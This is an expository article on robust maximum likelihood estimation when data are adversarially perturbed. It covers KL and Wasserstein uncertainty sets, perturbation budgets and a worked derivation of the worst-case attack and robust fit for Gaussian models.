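# Robust maximum likelihood and density estimation when data are adversarially perturbed

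## Maximum likelihood and what it assumes about the data

Maximum likelihood estimation is a standard way to fit a probability distribution to data. The analyst chooses a family of distributions, such as all bell curves, and picks the one that makes the observed data most probable. The same method fits a bell curve with two parameters and a neural network with millions, and in both cases it treats every recorded value as correct. Robust maximum likelihood drops this assumption. It allows for an adversary who can move the data points by a limited amount, and picks the distribution that makes the data most probable after the most damaging movement within that limit.

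### Likelihood and its logarithm

A model of coin tosses assigns a probability to each outcome. On a continuous scale, any exact value has probability zero, so a model of measurements assigns a density instead. A density is a non-negative function $p(x)$, and the area under it over an interval is the probability that a measurement falls in that interval. The total area is 1, but $p(x)$ can rise above 1 where the distribution is narrow. A density model is any model that assigns a probability or a density to every possible data point.

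Suppose the model has adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$, and that $n$ data points came from it independently of one another. Their joint density is then the product $p_\theta(x_1)\,p_\theta(x_2)\cdots p_\theta(x_n)$. With the data fixed and $\theta$ free to vary, this product is the likelihood, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ that makes it largest. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to compute with. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood, which peaks at the same $\theta$. Flipping the sign and dividing by $n$ gives the average negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

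$$\mathrm{NLL}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i)$$

A lower NLL is better. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For continuous data, the value of the NLL means little on its own. It can be negative, since a density can exceed 1, and recording lengths in millimetres instead of centimetres adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats per measurement to every model's score. Comparisons between models make sense only on the same data in the same units.

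### What minimizing the NLL aims at

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a model distribution $q$ stands in for the distribution $p$ that the data follow:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log q(x)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over draws from $p$. The divergence is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Moving one term across gives

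$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p),$$

where $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(x)]$ is the entropy of the data. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) goes through the remaining step. As the sample grows, the average NLL approaches the left-hand side. The entropy does not depend on the model, so whichever parameters minimize the expected NLL also minimize the KL divergence. For a finite sample the average NLL is an estimate of that target, and Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, describe maximum likelihood in just this way, as minimizing a sample estimate of the divergence.

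Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but the model treats it as fair. The log loss is then $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats on every toss. The coin's entropy accounts for 0.325 of this, and no model can achieve a lower average loss in the long run. The KL divergence accounts for the other 0.368, which is the most that a better fit could remove.

What maximum likelihood converges to depends on the distribution $p$ that the data follow. If the family contains $p$, the model is called correctly specified, and under standard conditions the estimate converges to $p$. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, argues that models are almost never correctly specified in practice, and that more data generally do not fix the problem. If the family does not contain $p$, maximum likelihood converges to the member closest to $p$ in KL divergence. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues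 (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, point out that this member need not be close to $p$ in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An adversary who alters the data makes matters worse by replacing $p$ with a different distribution. Maximum likelihood then converges to the best match to the altered distribution, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that match more precise.

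### The Gaussian estimates

For the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, calculus gives the estimates directly. With mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the average NLL is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v) + \frac{1}{2v}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\mu)^2.$$

Only the second term contains $\mu$. Its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is zero when the deviations $x_i-\mu$ sum to zero, so the estimate of $\mu$ is the sample mean. If $s$ is the average squared deviation from that mean, the derivative of the average NLL with respect to $v$ is $\frac{1}{2v} - \frac{s}{2v^2}$, which is zero at $v = s$. The estimated variance therefore has divisor $n$ rather than the $n-1$ used in many textbooks. At the optimum the second term is always ½, so the average NLL is $\frac12\ln(2\pi v)+\frac12$.

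The five points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7 have mean 1. Their squared deviations are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36, which sum to 50, so the variance is 10. A Gaussian with this mean and variance has an average NLL of $\frac12\ln(20\pi)+\frac12 = 2.570$ nats on these points.

When each data point has several measurements, the same steps apply with matrices. Let $S$ be the sample covariance matrix, the average of $(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top$ around the sample mean $\hat\mu$, and let $X$ be the inverse of the model's covariance matrix. With the model's mean set to $\hat\mu$, the part of the NLL that depends on $X$ is $\frac{1}{2}(-\log\det X + \mathrm{tr}(XS))$. Its gradient is $\frac{1}{2}(-X^{-1}+S)$, which is zero when the model's covariance equals $S$. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the problem has no solution when there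 are no more data points than dimensions. The centred points then have no spread in some direction, so shrinking the model's variance in that direction towards zero lowers the NLL without bound. For example, with a single data point in one dimension, narrowing the model's distribution around that point always lowers the NLL.

### How one point can dominate the average

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as its argument approaches zero, so a data point where the model has almost no density can add an arbitrarily large amount to the NLL. For the earlier coin that lands tails one time in ten, a model that gives tails a probability of one in a thousand scores 0.692 nats on average. The fair-coin model scores practically the same, even though its probabilities are off by 0.4 and the first model's by only about 0.1. Nearly all of the first model's score comes from the rare tails, and if it gave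 tails a probability of exactly zero, its score would be infinite. *Stable Global Weighting of Flow Mixtures using Simplex Exponential Moving Average* (2026) describes this effect on the fit as mode-covering, meaning that the model has to spread itself over every region where data occur.

That is useful when the data are genuine but dangerous when one point is not. The table gives the NLL of each of the five points under two Gaussians, one fitted to all five points and the other only to the first four. The second Gaussian has mean −0.5 and variance 1.25.

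| Point | NLL, fit to all five (nats) | NLL, fit to the first four (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.520 | 1.931 |
| −1 | 2.270 | 1.131 |
| 0 | 2.120 | 1.131 |
| 1 | 2.070 | 1.931 |
| 7 | 3.870 | 23.531 |
| Average of the five | 2.570 | 5.931 |

The four-point fit describes each of the four clustered points better than the five-point fit does, but its average log-likelihood over all five points is much worse, because the point at 7 alone contributes about four fifths of the total. Maximum likelihood therefore prefers a curve with eight times the variance, centred where only one of the five points lies. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018) objects that a few outlying observations can in this way rule out a model that fits the majority well.

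*Une alternative robuste au maximum de vraisemblance* (2017) gives a more extreme example. A million observations come from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown upper limit, which is actually 1. The maximum likelihood estimate of the limit is the largest observation, since any smaller value would give that observation probability zero. If a clerical error records one observation as 100, the estimate moves from about 1 to 100.

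Less extreme perturbations can also cause trouble. For a fixed Gaussian, a point's NLL grows with its squared distance from the mean, so a small shift away from the mean adds more to the NLL when the point starts farther out. Under the five-point fit, moving a point from 1 to 2 adds 0.05 nats to its NLL, while moving one from 7 to 8 adds 0.65.

An obvious response is to replace the logarithm with a function that penalizes improbable points less. *Robust Hypothesis Testing via Lq-Likelihood* (2013) uses the Lq-likelihood, which replaces $\log u$ with a function that never drops below $-1/(1-q)$, where $q$ is a constant, and that approaches $\log u$ as $q$ tends to 1. At $q = 0.9$, no point can contribute less than −10, however improbable it is. The disadvantage is that, as Jewson and colleagues recount, the logarithmic score is the only one that is both proper (a forecaster gets the best expected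 score by stating their true beliefs) and local (the score depends only on the probability given to what actually happened). They also grant that the tails matter for some purposes, such as setting odds, where losses have no upper limit. Robust maximum likelihood instead keeps the logarithm and changes the data on which the model has to score well.

### What people use density models for

Papamakarios and colleagues describe two basic operations that a fitted density model offers, evaluating the density at a point and drawing new samples. Altered data can make either unreliable. The alterations can be in the training data or in the points that the fitted model later scores.

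Anomaly detection uses the first operation, flagging any item whose NLL exceeds some threshold, say 5 nats. With the four-point Gaussian, the value 7 scores 23.5 and is flagged. If 7 was among the training data, it scores 3.87 and passes, so a bad point in the training set can prevent itself and similar points from being flagged. Changes made after training do at least as much damage. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) started with a photograph of a frog to which Glow, a neural density model, gave an NLL of 1.6. They raised the score to 150 by changing each pixel slightly. They also tuned an image of random noise until it scored 4.2, much closer to the score of the unaltered frog. Their intended application is medical imaging, where software of this kind screens scans for abnormalities and a manipulated score could lead to a false diagnosis.

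In compression, the average NLL in bits is the average length of the compressed message, because an ideal code uses about $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits for an outcome to which the model gives probability $q(x)$. The 90% coin needs an average of 0.47 bits per toss with the right model and one bit with the fair-coin model. If tampered training data led to the wrong model, later messages will be longer on average. Tampering with a single message under a sound model adds fewer bits overall, but an outcome with probability one in a thousand still takes about ten bits.

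The point at 7 changes the shape of the fitted Gaussian, which makes its samples less representative of most of the data. Four of the five points lie between −2 and 1, but the Gaussian fitted to all five puts only a third of its samples in that range, while the Gaussian fitted to those four puts 82% there. The point at 7 also affects inference about the parameters. It moves the estimated mean from −0.5 to 1, so the typical value appears to be above zero instead of below it.

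### Measuring movement and planning for the worst

To limit an adversary one needs a measure of how far the data have moved, and the KL divergence is a bad one. Let one distribution put half its probability at 0 and half at 10, and let a second put half at 1 and half at 12. The two have no point in common, so the KL divergence between them is infinite, and it would be just as infinite if the shifts were a thousandth of the size. The Wasserstein distance instead counts the movement. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with piles of dirt: it is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other, when cost is the amount moved times the distance. In the example the cheapest plan carries the half at 0 to 1 and the half at 10 to 12, for an average movement of ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5. The crossed plan, 0 to 12 and 10 to 1, would average 10.5. In general,

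$$W_r(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,\|x-x'\|^r\Big)^{1/r},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for carrying $P$ onto $Q$. The choice $r=1$ gives the average movement, 1.5 here. With $r=2$ distances enter squared, long moves count for more, and the example gives $\sqrt{2.5}\approx 1.58$. By this measure the clerical error among a million observations is tiny, an average movement of at most 0.0001, although it shifts the maximum likelihood estimate by 99.

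Robust optimization is the general recipe for making a choice when the inputs may be wrong: list the inputs one is prepared to face, and choose whatever does best against the worst of them. Kuhn and colleagues treat it as a zero-sum game in which the decision-maker moves first and an adversary then picks the most harmful distribution within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the one estimated from the sample. Their motive is partly ordinary sampling error. A sample never matches its source exactly, and a decision tuned to the sample tends to look better on it than it will later prove to be. The same recipe covers deliberate tampering. For density models the decision is the choice of $\theta$ and the loss is the NLL, which gives

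$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,W_r(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[-\log p_\theta(x)],$$

with $\hat P$ standing for the observed data. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ brings back ordinary maximum likelihood. Other limits on the adversary are possible, such as a cap on how far each single point may move. Under either kind of limit, the robust Gaussian for the five points has a variance above 10.

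## Choosing the aim, the adversary and the objective

"Robust" can refer to two different aims. One is to keep a density model's NLL low when someone perturbs the points it scores, as anomaly detection requires. The other is to use perturbed data to estimate the clean density accurately, meaning the density the data followed before anyone altered them. A hospital studying how a blood value varies among its patients wants the accurate estimate, and may never use the model to score a new record.

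Pope and colleagues aim for low negative log-likelihood (NLL) on perturbed points, so they compare a model's log-likelihood before and after an attack. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, aim for an accurate parameter estimate, and mostly measure its expected squared distance from the true parameter. Researchers can compute that distance only in simulations, where they know the true parameter. More data may not shrink it because, as Chao and Dobriban point out, a perturbation often leaves the parameter unidentifiable, meaning that several clean distributions could have produced the same perturbed data. For example, if a scale may read up to half a gram too high or too low, no number of weighings on it can guarantee an estimate of the average weight with an error below half a gram.

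The two aims also call for different attacks. Take the five points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7 again, and let an adversary move each by at most 0.5. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) considers an attacker who wants to change the estimate as much as possible. If the estimate is the sample mean, this attacker moves all five points by 0.5 in the same direction, for example raising the mean from 1 to 1.5. Under the Gaussian fitted to the original points, with mean 1 and variance 10, that attack raises the average NLL by only 0.0125 nats. An attacker who wants to raise the NLL instead pushes every point away from 1. This adds 0.13 nats, about ten times as much, but shifts the sample mean by no more than 0.3.

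### What the adversary can touch and what they know

Pope and colleagues attack a finished model by perturbing the test points. Lai and Bayraktar consider an adversary with access to the database, who can alter every record before the analyst fits a model. A badly calibrated instrument perturbs both the training and the test data. If it adds the same constant to every reading, the fitted model's NLL on the test data is no worse than it would be without the error, but its estimate of the clean density is shifted by that constant.

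An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as its access to the data. Moving each of the five points 0.5 to the left or right at random adds 0.0125 nats on average. The attacker who added 0.13 nats had to know the model's mean.

Chao and Dobriban order their adversaries by how much coordination each is allowed. The weakest adds one constant to every observation. A stronger one can change the distribution of the observations, for instance by raising only the values above the true mean, but must keep the observations independent. The strongest can coordinate its changes across the sample. In one of their examples, the adversary adds a multiple of $\bar X-\theta$ to every point, where $\bar X$ is the sample mean and $\theta$ the true one. If the true mean is 0 and the sample mean is 0.1, adding $\bar X-\theta$ to each point moves the sample mean to 0.2 and doubles the sampling error.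 A real attacker is unlikely to know $\theta$, but an estimator that withstands this adversary also withstands less informed ones.

Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, similarly argue that an adversary who sees the whole data set can imitate any independent contamination by replacing the data with fresh draws from the contaminated distribution, and can then do more damage. This argument does not account for the adversary's budget, which may not allow enough movement to imitate a distant outlier.

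### Kinds of budget

A per-point budget caps the length of each movement, $\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$, and the choice of norm matters when a data point has many coordinates. Pope and colleagues use Euclidean length in their Gaussian theory, but in their image experiments they cap the change to each pixel value, at 8 for the frog picture. That picture has 3,072 pixel values, so changing all of them by 8 gives a Euclidean length of about 443.

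An average budget limits $\frac1n\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^r$ to $\varepsilon^r$, and the adversary decides how to divide the movement among the points. Lai and Bayraktar note that as the exponent $r$ tends to zero, any non-zero movement counts as one, whatever its length, so the budget limits only the number of altered points.

For binary data, the natural budget is the number of bits the adversary may flip. Even a budget of three flips lets the adversary turn a 100-bit string into any of 166,750 others.

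Huber contamination is the classic model of outliers. The analyst wants to learn about $P$, but the data come from

$$Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon P',$$

where $P'$ can be any distribution whatsoever. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, on average, consists of arbitrary outliers and the rest is untouched. Chao and Dobriban contrast two constraints on a clean observation $X$ and its perturbed version $X'$. Small shifts satisfy $\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|\le\varepsilon$, while contamination satisfies $\mathbb{P}[X\ne X']\le\varepsilon$. They treat the latter as equivalent to Huber's model, although it is slightly more permissive. An adversary who replaces the largest 1% of the values satisfies it with $\varepsilon=0.01$, but Huber's formula only covers replacing a random 1%.

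The table shows how much budget each of two attacks on the five points would need.

| Budget | Quantity that it limits | Moving all five points by 0.5 | Moving one point by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-point | largest movement | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average, $r=2$ | root mean square movement | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| Average, $r=1$ | mean movement | 0.5 | 1 |
| Huber fraction | share of points replaced | 100% | 20% |

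Chao and Dobriban illustrate the small shift with tissue images from several hospitals, where slight differences in imaging technique make every image from one hospital look slightly different from those from another. Other data have both small shifts and outliers. Welte, Jaulin and colleagues, in *Robust Data Processing in the Presence of Uncertainty and Outliers* (2016), describe radar localization, where every reading has some measurement error and some signals have bounced off the wrong object. A per-point budget wide enough for the stray reflections would be far too wide for all the other readings, so it makes more sense to combine a small per-point budget with a Huber fraction. However, protection against one kind of damage can weaken protection against the other. Lai and Bayraktar find that the estimator least affected by small movements of all the points performs poorly against outliers,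 and they design compromises between the two kinds of protection.

### The min-max objective

With a per-point budget, robust maximum likelihood solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i).$$

For each candidate $\theta$, the adversary moves each data point separately to the most damaging position within $\varepsilon$ of it, and the analyst picks the $\theta$ with the lowest resulting average loss. Fertis built an estimator of this kind for the multivariate Gaussian in *A robust optimization approach to statistical estimation problems* (2009), using a set of possible positions around the data. In the Wasserstein version introduced earlier, the adversary can instead pick any distribution $Q$ with $W_r(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon$, where $\hat P$ puts weight $1/n$ on each data point.

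Everything that the per-point adversary can do is also open to the adversary in the Wasserstein ball. Suppose $Q$ puts weight $1/n$ on each moved point $x_i+\delta_i$, and no movement is longer than $\varepsilon$. Then

$$W_r(Q,\hat P)\ \le\ \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\delta_i\|^r\Big)^{1/r}\ \le\ \max_i\|\delta_i\|\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because moving each $x_i$ to $x_i+\delta_i$ is one possible transport plan, and the Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all plans. The second holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. So $Q$ lies in the ball, and the maximum over this larger set is at least as high. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) proves a related result for a certain class of losses, namely that the worst case over the ball is at least the average of the worst cases when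 each data point has its own ball of the same radius.

The per-point budget is also a Wasserstein ball, with $r=\infty$, where the distance is the longest movement in the best plan. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the worst case over this ball equals the average of the per-point worst cases. It connects this result with adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed copies of its data. Kuhn and colleagues show that lowering $r$ at a fixed $\varepsilon$ can only enlarge the ball.

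On the five points, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the Gaussian held at mean 1 and variance 10, the per-point adversary adds 0.13 nats. With $r=2$ the adversary adds 0.17 nats by moving the point at 7 almost a full unit and the point at 0 hardly at all. With $r=1$, an adversary that must move whole points does best when it uses all its allowed movement to take the point at 7 to 9.5, which adds 0.36 nats.

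But a distribution in the ball can also move only part of a point's weight, and with $r=1$ this makes the objective useless for a Gaussian. Moving a tenth of the 7's weight by 25 uses the same budget and adds 0.93 nats. Moving a hundredth of it by 250 adds 6.6, and the increase has no upper bound, because the budget used grows in proportion to the distance while the Gaussian NLL grows with its square. Kuhn and colleagues therefore require that the loss grow no faster than the $r$-th power of distance, and for the Gaussian $r=2$ is enough.

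In both versions, the adversary acts after $\theta$ is chosen, which fits attacks on a finished model. Someone who tampers with training data acts before the fit, and the objective then gives only an indirect guarantee. If the tampering moved no point by more than $\varepsilon$, each clean point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded one, so the worst-case NLL around the recorded points is an upper bound on the NLL of the clean points. Minimizing the worst-case NLL lowers this bound, but the estimated parameters can still be wrong.

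The size of the error depends on what the adversary did. Suppose the clean data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the sample is very large, and the adversary has used a per-point budget of 0.5. If they pulled the points towards the centre, ordinary maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 0.65, and robust maximum likelihood with $\varepsilon=0.5$ gives 1.03, which is almost exactly right. If they pushed the points outwards, the ordinary estimate is 1.43 and the robust one is 1.90, which is worse. The robust fit widens the Gaussian in both cases because it guards against high NLL, and the direction in which the points moved cannot be determined from the data. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Bertsimas and Nohadani, 2019) reports that, in simulations where the data contained errors, robust estimates were more accurate than classical ones over a range of budget sizes.

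### Sets that reweight outcomes

Some robust estimators limit the adversary by KL divergence instead. If the divergence is measured from the empirical distribution, the adversary can only change the weights of the observed points. Raising the weight of the 7 from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowering the other four weights to 0.15 each gives a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and increases the average NLL from 2.57 to about 2.90. The adversary cannot turn the 7 into a 7.5, however large the KL budget. Kuhn and colleagues criticize KL sets for this, because a decision that is robust in this sense ignores every event missing from the sample.

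Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2020), avoid part of this problem by centring the set on a fitted parametric model. They study a response $Y$ whose distribution depends on a covariate $X$, such as the number of patients at a clinic on days of different temperature. For each observed value $\hat x_c$ of the covariate, the model has a fitted response distribution from an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. The adversary may replace this distribution with another member of the same family within KL divergence $\rho_c$. They may also change how often each covariate value occurs, subject to

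$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_X\,\|\,\hat P_X)+\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}[\rho_c]\le\varepsilon,$$

so the allowances $\rho_c$ use up part of the total. If every $\rho_c$ is zero, the covariate values are all distinct and the analyst fits each response distribution to its own observation, only the reweighting of data points remains. Nguyen and colleagues considered a single KL limit on the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ as well. They rejected it as potentially too conservative, because it amounts to letting the adversary choose the $\rho_c$.

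Suppose the fitted model for the number of patients on a mild day is a Poisson distribution with mean 4. Raising the mean to 5 gives a distribution with a KL divergence of 0.116 nats from the fitted model. This change multiplies the probability of an empty clinic by 0.37 and the probability of eight patients by 2.19. The adversary can therefore raise the probability of counts that never occurred in the sample, but not of outcomes that are impossible under the model, such as a fractional number of patients.

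Nguyen and colleagues find the Wasserstein distance awkward for counts. The usual distance treats a change from 1 to 2 the same as a change from 1,000 to 1,001, although the two mean quite different things. An analyst who doubts the frequencies in a model has good reason to use a KL set, but a KL set poorly describes an instrument that shifts every reading slightly.

### Clean NLL, worst-case NLL and sensitivity

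Three numbers describe a fixed model's performance under a given perturbation budget. Its clean NLL is the average on unperturbed data. Its worst-case NLL is the average after the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Its sensitivity is the worst-case NLL minus the clean NLL. Pope and colleagues also use this quantity, written in terms of log-likelihoods. For the single frog picture, their attack implies a sensitivity of at least 148.

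Robust maximum likelihood minimizes the worst-case NLL, and minimizing the sensitivity instead would be a mistake. The table compares three zero-mean Gaussians on standard normal data, under a per-point perturbation budget of 0.5.

| Model's standard deviation | Clean NLL | Worst-case NLL | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.419 | 1.943 | 0.524 |
| 1.43 | 1.521 | 1.777 | 0.256 |
| 1,000 | 7.827 | 7.827 | 0.0000005 |

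The middle row has the lowest worst-case NLL that any Gaussian can reach here. The last row has practically no sensitivity because its density is nearly flat, so a point's score barely changes wherever an adversary moves it. The flatness also makes the density useless, because an ordinary value scores almost the same as one twenty standard deviations away.

The slope of the loss explains the last column. Kuhn and colleagues show that the sensitivity is at most the budget $\varepsilon$ times the steepest slope of the loss. For a Gaussian, the slope grows without limit away from the mean, so this bound is infinite. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) gives a bound that works better here. It is $\varepsilon$ times the typical size of the gradient at the data, plus a remainder for how much the gradient changes as the data are perturbed. The size of the gradient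 of a Gaussian's NLL is the distance from the mean divided by the variance, so raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1,000 makes it a million times smaller at every point.

Pope and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a spherical Gaussian, repeatedly refitting it to attacked samples, eventually brings the loss in log-likelihood under attack below any chosen level with high probability. Each round multiplies the variance by the same factor, so the guarantee comes from flattening the density. They also show that the clean log-likelihood falls further with every round.

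High sensitivity, for its part, does not prove that a model is wrong. Let the data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviations 1 and 0.01 along the two axes, and let the model be exactly this density. Moving the central point by 0.1 along the wide axis adds $0.1^2/(2\cdot1^2)=0.005$ nats. Along the narrow axis the same movement adds

$$\frac{0.1^2}{2\cdot0.01^2}=50\ \text{nats}.$$

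Pope and colleagues prove more generally that the most damaging direction in which to move a point from the centre of a Gaussian is the one in which the data vary least. The moved point's poor score is appropriate, since the point lies ten standard deviations from the centre, where clean data would practically never fall.

A model can avoid this sensitivity only by being less accurate. With the narrow axis widened from 0.01 to 0.1, the movement raises the NLL by 0.5 nats instead of 50, but the average clean NLL rises by 1.8 nats. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely such perturbations are. Part of the frog's 148 may have the same cause. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the true density of photographs is presumably very narrow in many directions, and even a perfect model would be sensitive.

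### Setting the budget from measurement error

It is best to choose $\varepsilon$ from what is known about the instrument. Lengths rounded to the nearest centimetre are off by at most half a centimetre, which gives a per-point budget of 0.5 cm. Many instruments have only a typical error, with no fixed limit. If the errors have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average budget with $r=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$ matches them, because it limits the root mean square movement to 0.2. If the errors are also Gaussian, a per-point budget of 0.6, or three standard deviations, would cover 99.7% of them, but about 2,700 in a million readings would still exceed it.

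When each data point has several measurements, their units matter. If height is recorded to within 0.5 cm and weight to within 0.1 kg, a single budget of 0.5 in those units lets the weights move five times as far as their error limit allows. Dividing each measurement by its own error limit first solves this, because a cap of 1 on every coordinate then matches both limits.

Sampling error is a separate reason for a budget. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) uses one number for how far an attacker can move a point and another for the radius of a Wasserstein ball around the sample. The radius can shrink roughly as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ data points in $d\ge2$ dimensions while the ball still contains the true distribution with a given confidence. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. More data does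 not reduce the attacker's budget, just as taking more readings from an inaccurate scale does not make the scale accurate. Choosing the radius for statistical performance requires tuning, which comes up again with covariance matrices.

When the adversary is a deliberate attacker, no specification sheet gives $\varepsilon$. Lai and Bayraktar justify their limit by arguing that people would notice an image distorted too much. On that reasoning, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change people would not notice, and an analyst can estimate it by showing people altered examples.

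## Solving the Gaussian case by hand

For a Gaussian, both halves of the min-max problem, the adversary's and the analyst's, have answers that need little more than calculus.

### The worst position for one point

Let the model have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $K$, and let the adversary move a point $x$ by a vector $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. Only the quadratic term of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on where the point is, so the adversary solves

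$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \tfrac12\,(x-\mu+\delta)^\top K^{-1}(x-\mu+\delta).$$

This function curves upward in every direction, so its maximum lies at the edge of the allowed ball, and the adversary uses the whole budget. Pope and colleagues find the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown $\eta$ that enforces the limit on length. They flip the sign of the objective and look for a stationary point of

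$$-\tfrac12\,(x-\mu+\delta)^\top K^{-1}(x-\mu+\delta)+\eta\,(\delta^\top\delta-\varepsilon^2).$$

Setting the gradient with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives $(K^{-1}-2\eta I)\,\delta=K^{-1}(\mu-x)$.

The equation becomes simpler when the coordinate axes point along the eigenvectors of $K$, the directions in which the Gaussian's coordinates vary independently. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance along axis $i$ and $d_i$ for the coordinate of $x-\mu$ on that axis. The matrix equation then splits into one equation per axis, and the limit on length fixes $\eta$:

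$$\delta_i=\frac{d_i}{2\eta\lambda_i-1},\qquad \sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{(2\eta\lambda_i-1)^2}=\varepsilon^2.$$

The theorem as printed in the original has the matrix $U^\top K$ where it should have the vector of coordinates $U^\top(\mu-x)$ ($U$ holds the eigenvectors). The proof in the appendix is therefore the better reference for checking this derivation.

The equation for $\eta$ can have several solutions. The right one satisfies $2\eta\lambda_i\ge1$ on every axis, because the Lagrangian is then a convex function of $\delta$ and its stationary point is its minimum. The term $\eta(\delta^\top\delta-\varepsilon^2)$ is never positive within the budget, so no other allowed movement can do more damage. The length of $\delta$ falls steadily as $\eta$ increases from $1/(2\lambda_{\min})$, so bisection can find the value of $\eta$ that gives length $\varepsilon$.

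Since the denominators are positive, the point moves outward along every axis. The denominator is smallest on the narrowest axis, so most of the movement tends to be along that axis. Take a Gaussian centred at the origin with variances 4 and 1, a point at (2, 1) and a budget of 1. Solving gives $2\eta\approx2.041$, so the point moves by (0.279, 0.960) and its NLL rises by 1.571 nats. Moving it the same distance directly away from the mean adds only 1.094 nats. Moving it along the gradient of the NLL, the direction in which the NLL rises fastest at the starting point, adds 1.543 nats, so an attacker who knew only that gradient would do almost as well here.

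If the Gaussian is spherical, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, all the denominators are equal and $\delta$ is parallel to $x-\mu$. The worst movement is then straight away from the mean,

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{x-\mu}{\|x-\mu\|},$$

and it adds $(2\varepsilon\|x-\mu\|+\varepsilon^2)/(2\sigma^2)$ nats. The variance affects the size of the damage but not the direction of the movement.

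For a point exactly at the mean, every $d_i$ is zero, so the per-axis equations allow movement only along an axis where $2\eta\lambda_i=1$. Moving a distance $\varepsilon$ along an axis with variance $\lambda$ adds $\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda)$ nats, so the adversary does the most damage along the axis with the smallest variance, as in the earlier example with a very narrow axis. Moving either way along that axis has the same effect.

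Something similar happens to points away from the mean if they have no component along the narrowest axis. For these points, the printed equation for $\eta$ may have no valid solution. In the Gaussian with variances 4 and 1, a point at (2, 0) moves straight out along the wide axis for budgets up to 2/3. With a larger budget, it moves exactly 2/3 along that axis and uses the rest to move up or down along the narrow one. At $\varepsilon=1$ the movement is (0.667, ±0.745), which adds 0.667 nats, compared with 0.625 for moving straight out.

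### The robust fit in one dimension

On a line, the adversary pushes every point directly away from $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$, and a point at distance $|x_i-\mu|$ ends up at distance $|x_i-\mu|+\varepsilon$. With a per-point budget, the worst-case NLL is therefore

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\frac{1}{2v}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|x_i-\mu|+\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

This has the same form as the ordinary Gaussian NLL, so the best variance $v$ is the average of $(|x_i-\mu|+\varepsilon)^2$. The best $\mu$ makes that average as small as possible. Expanding the square shows where it lies:

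$$\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2+2\varepsilon\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|x_i-\mu|+\varepsilon^2.$$

The mean of the data minimizes the average squared deviation, and the median minimizes the average absolute deviation. The robust $\mu$ lies between them and moves from the mean towards the median as $\varepsilon$ grows.

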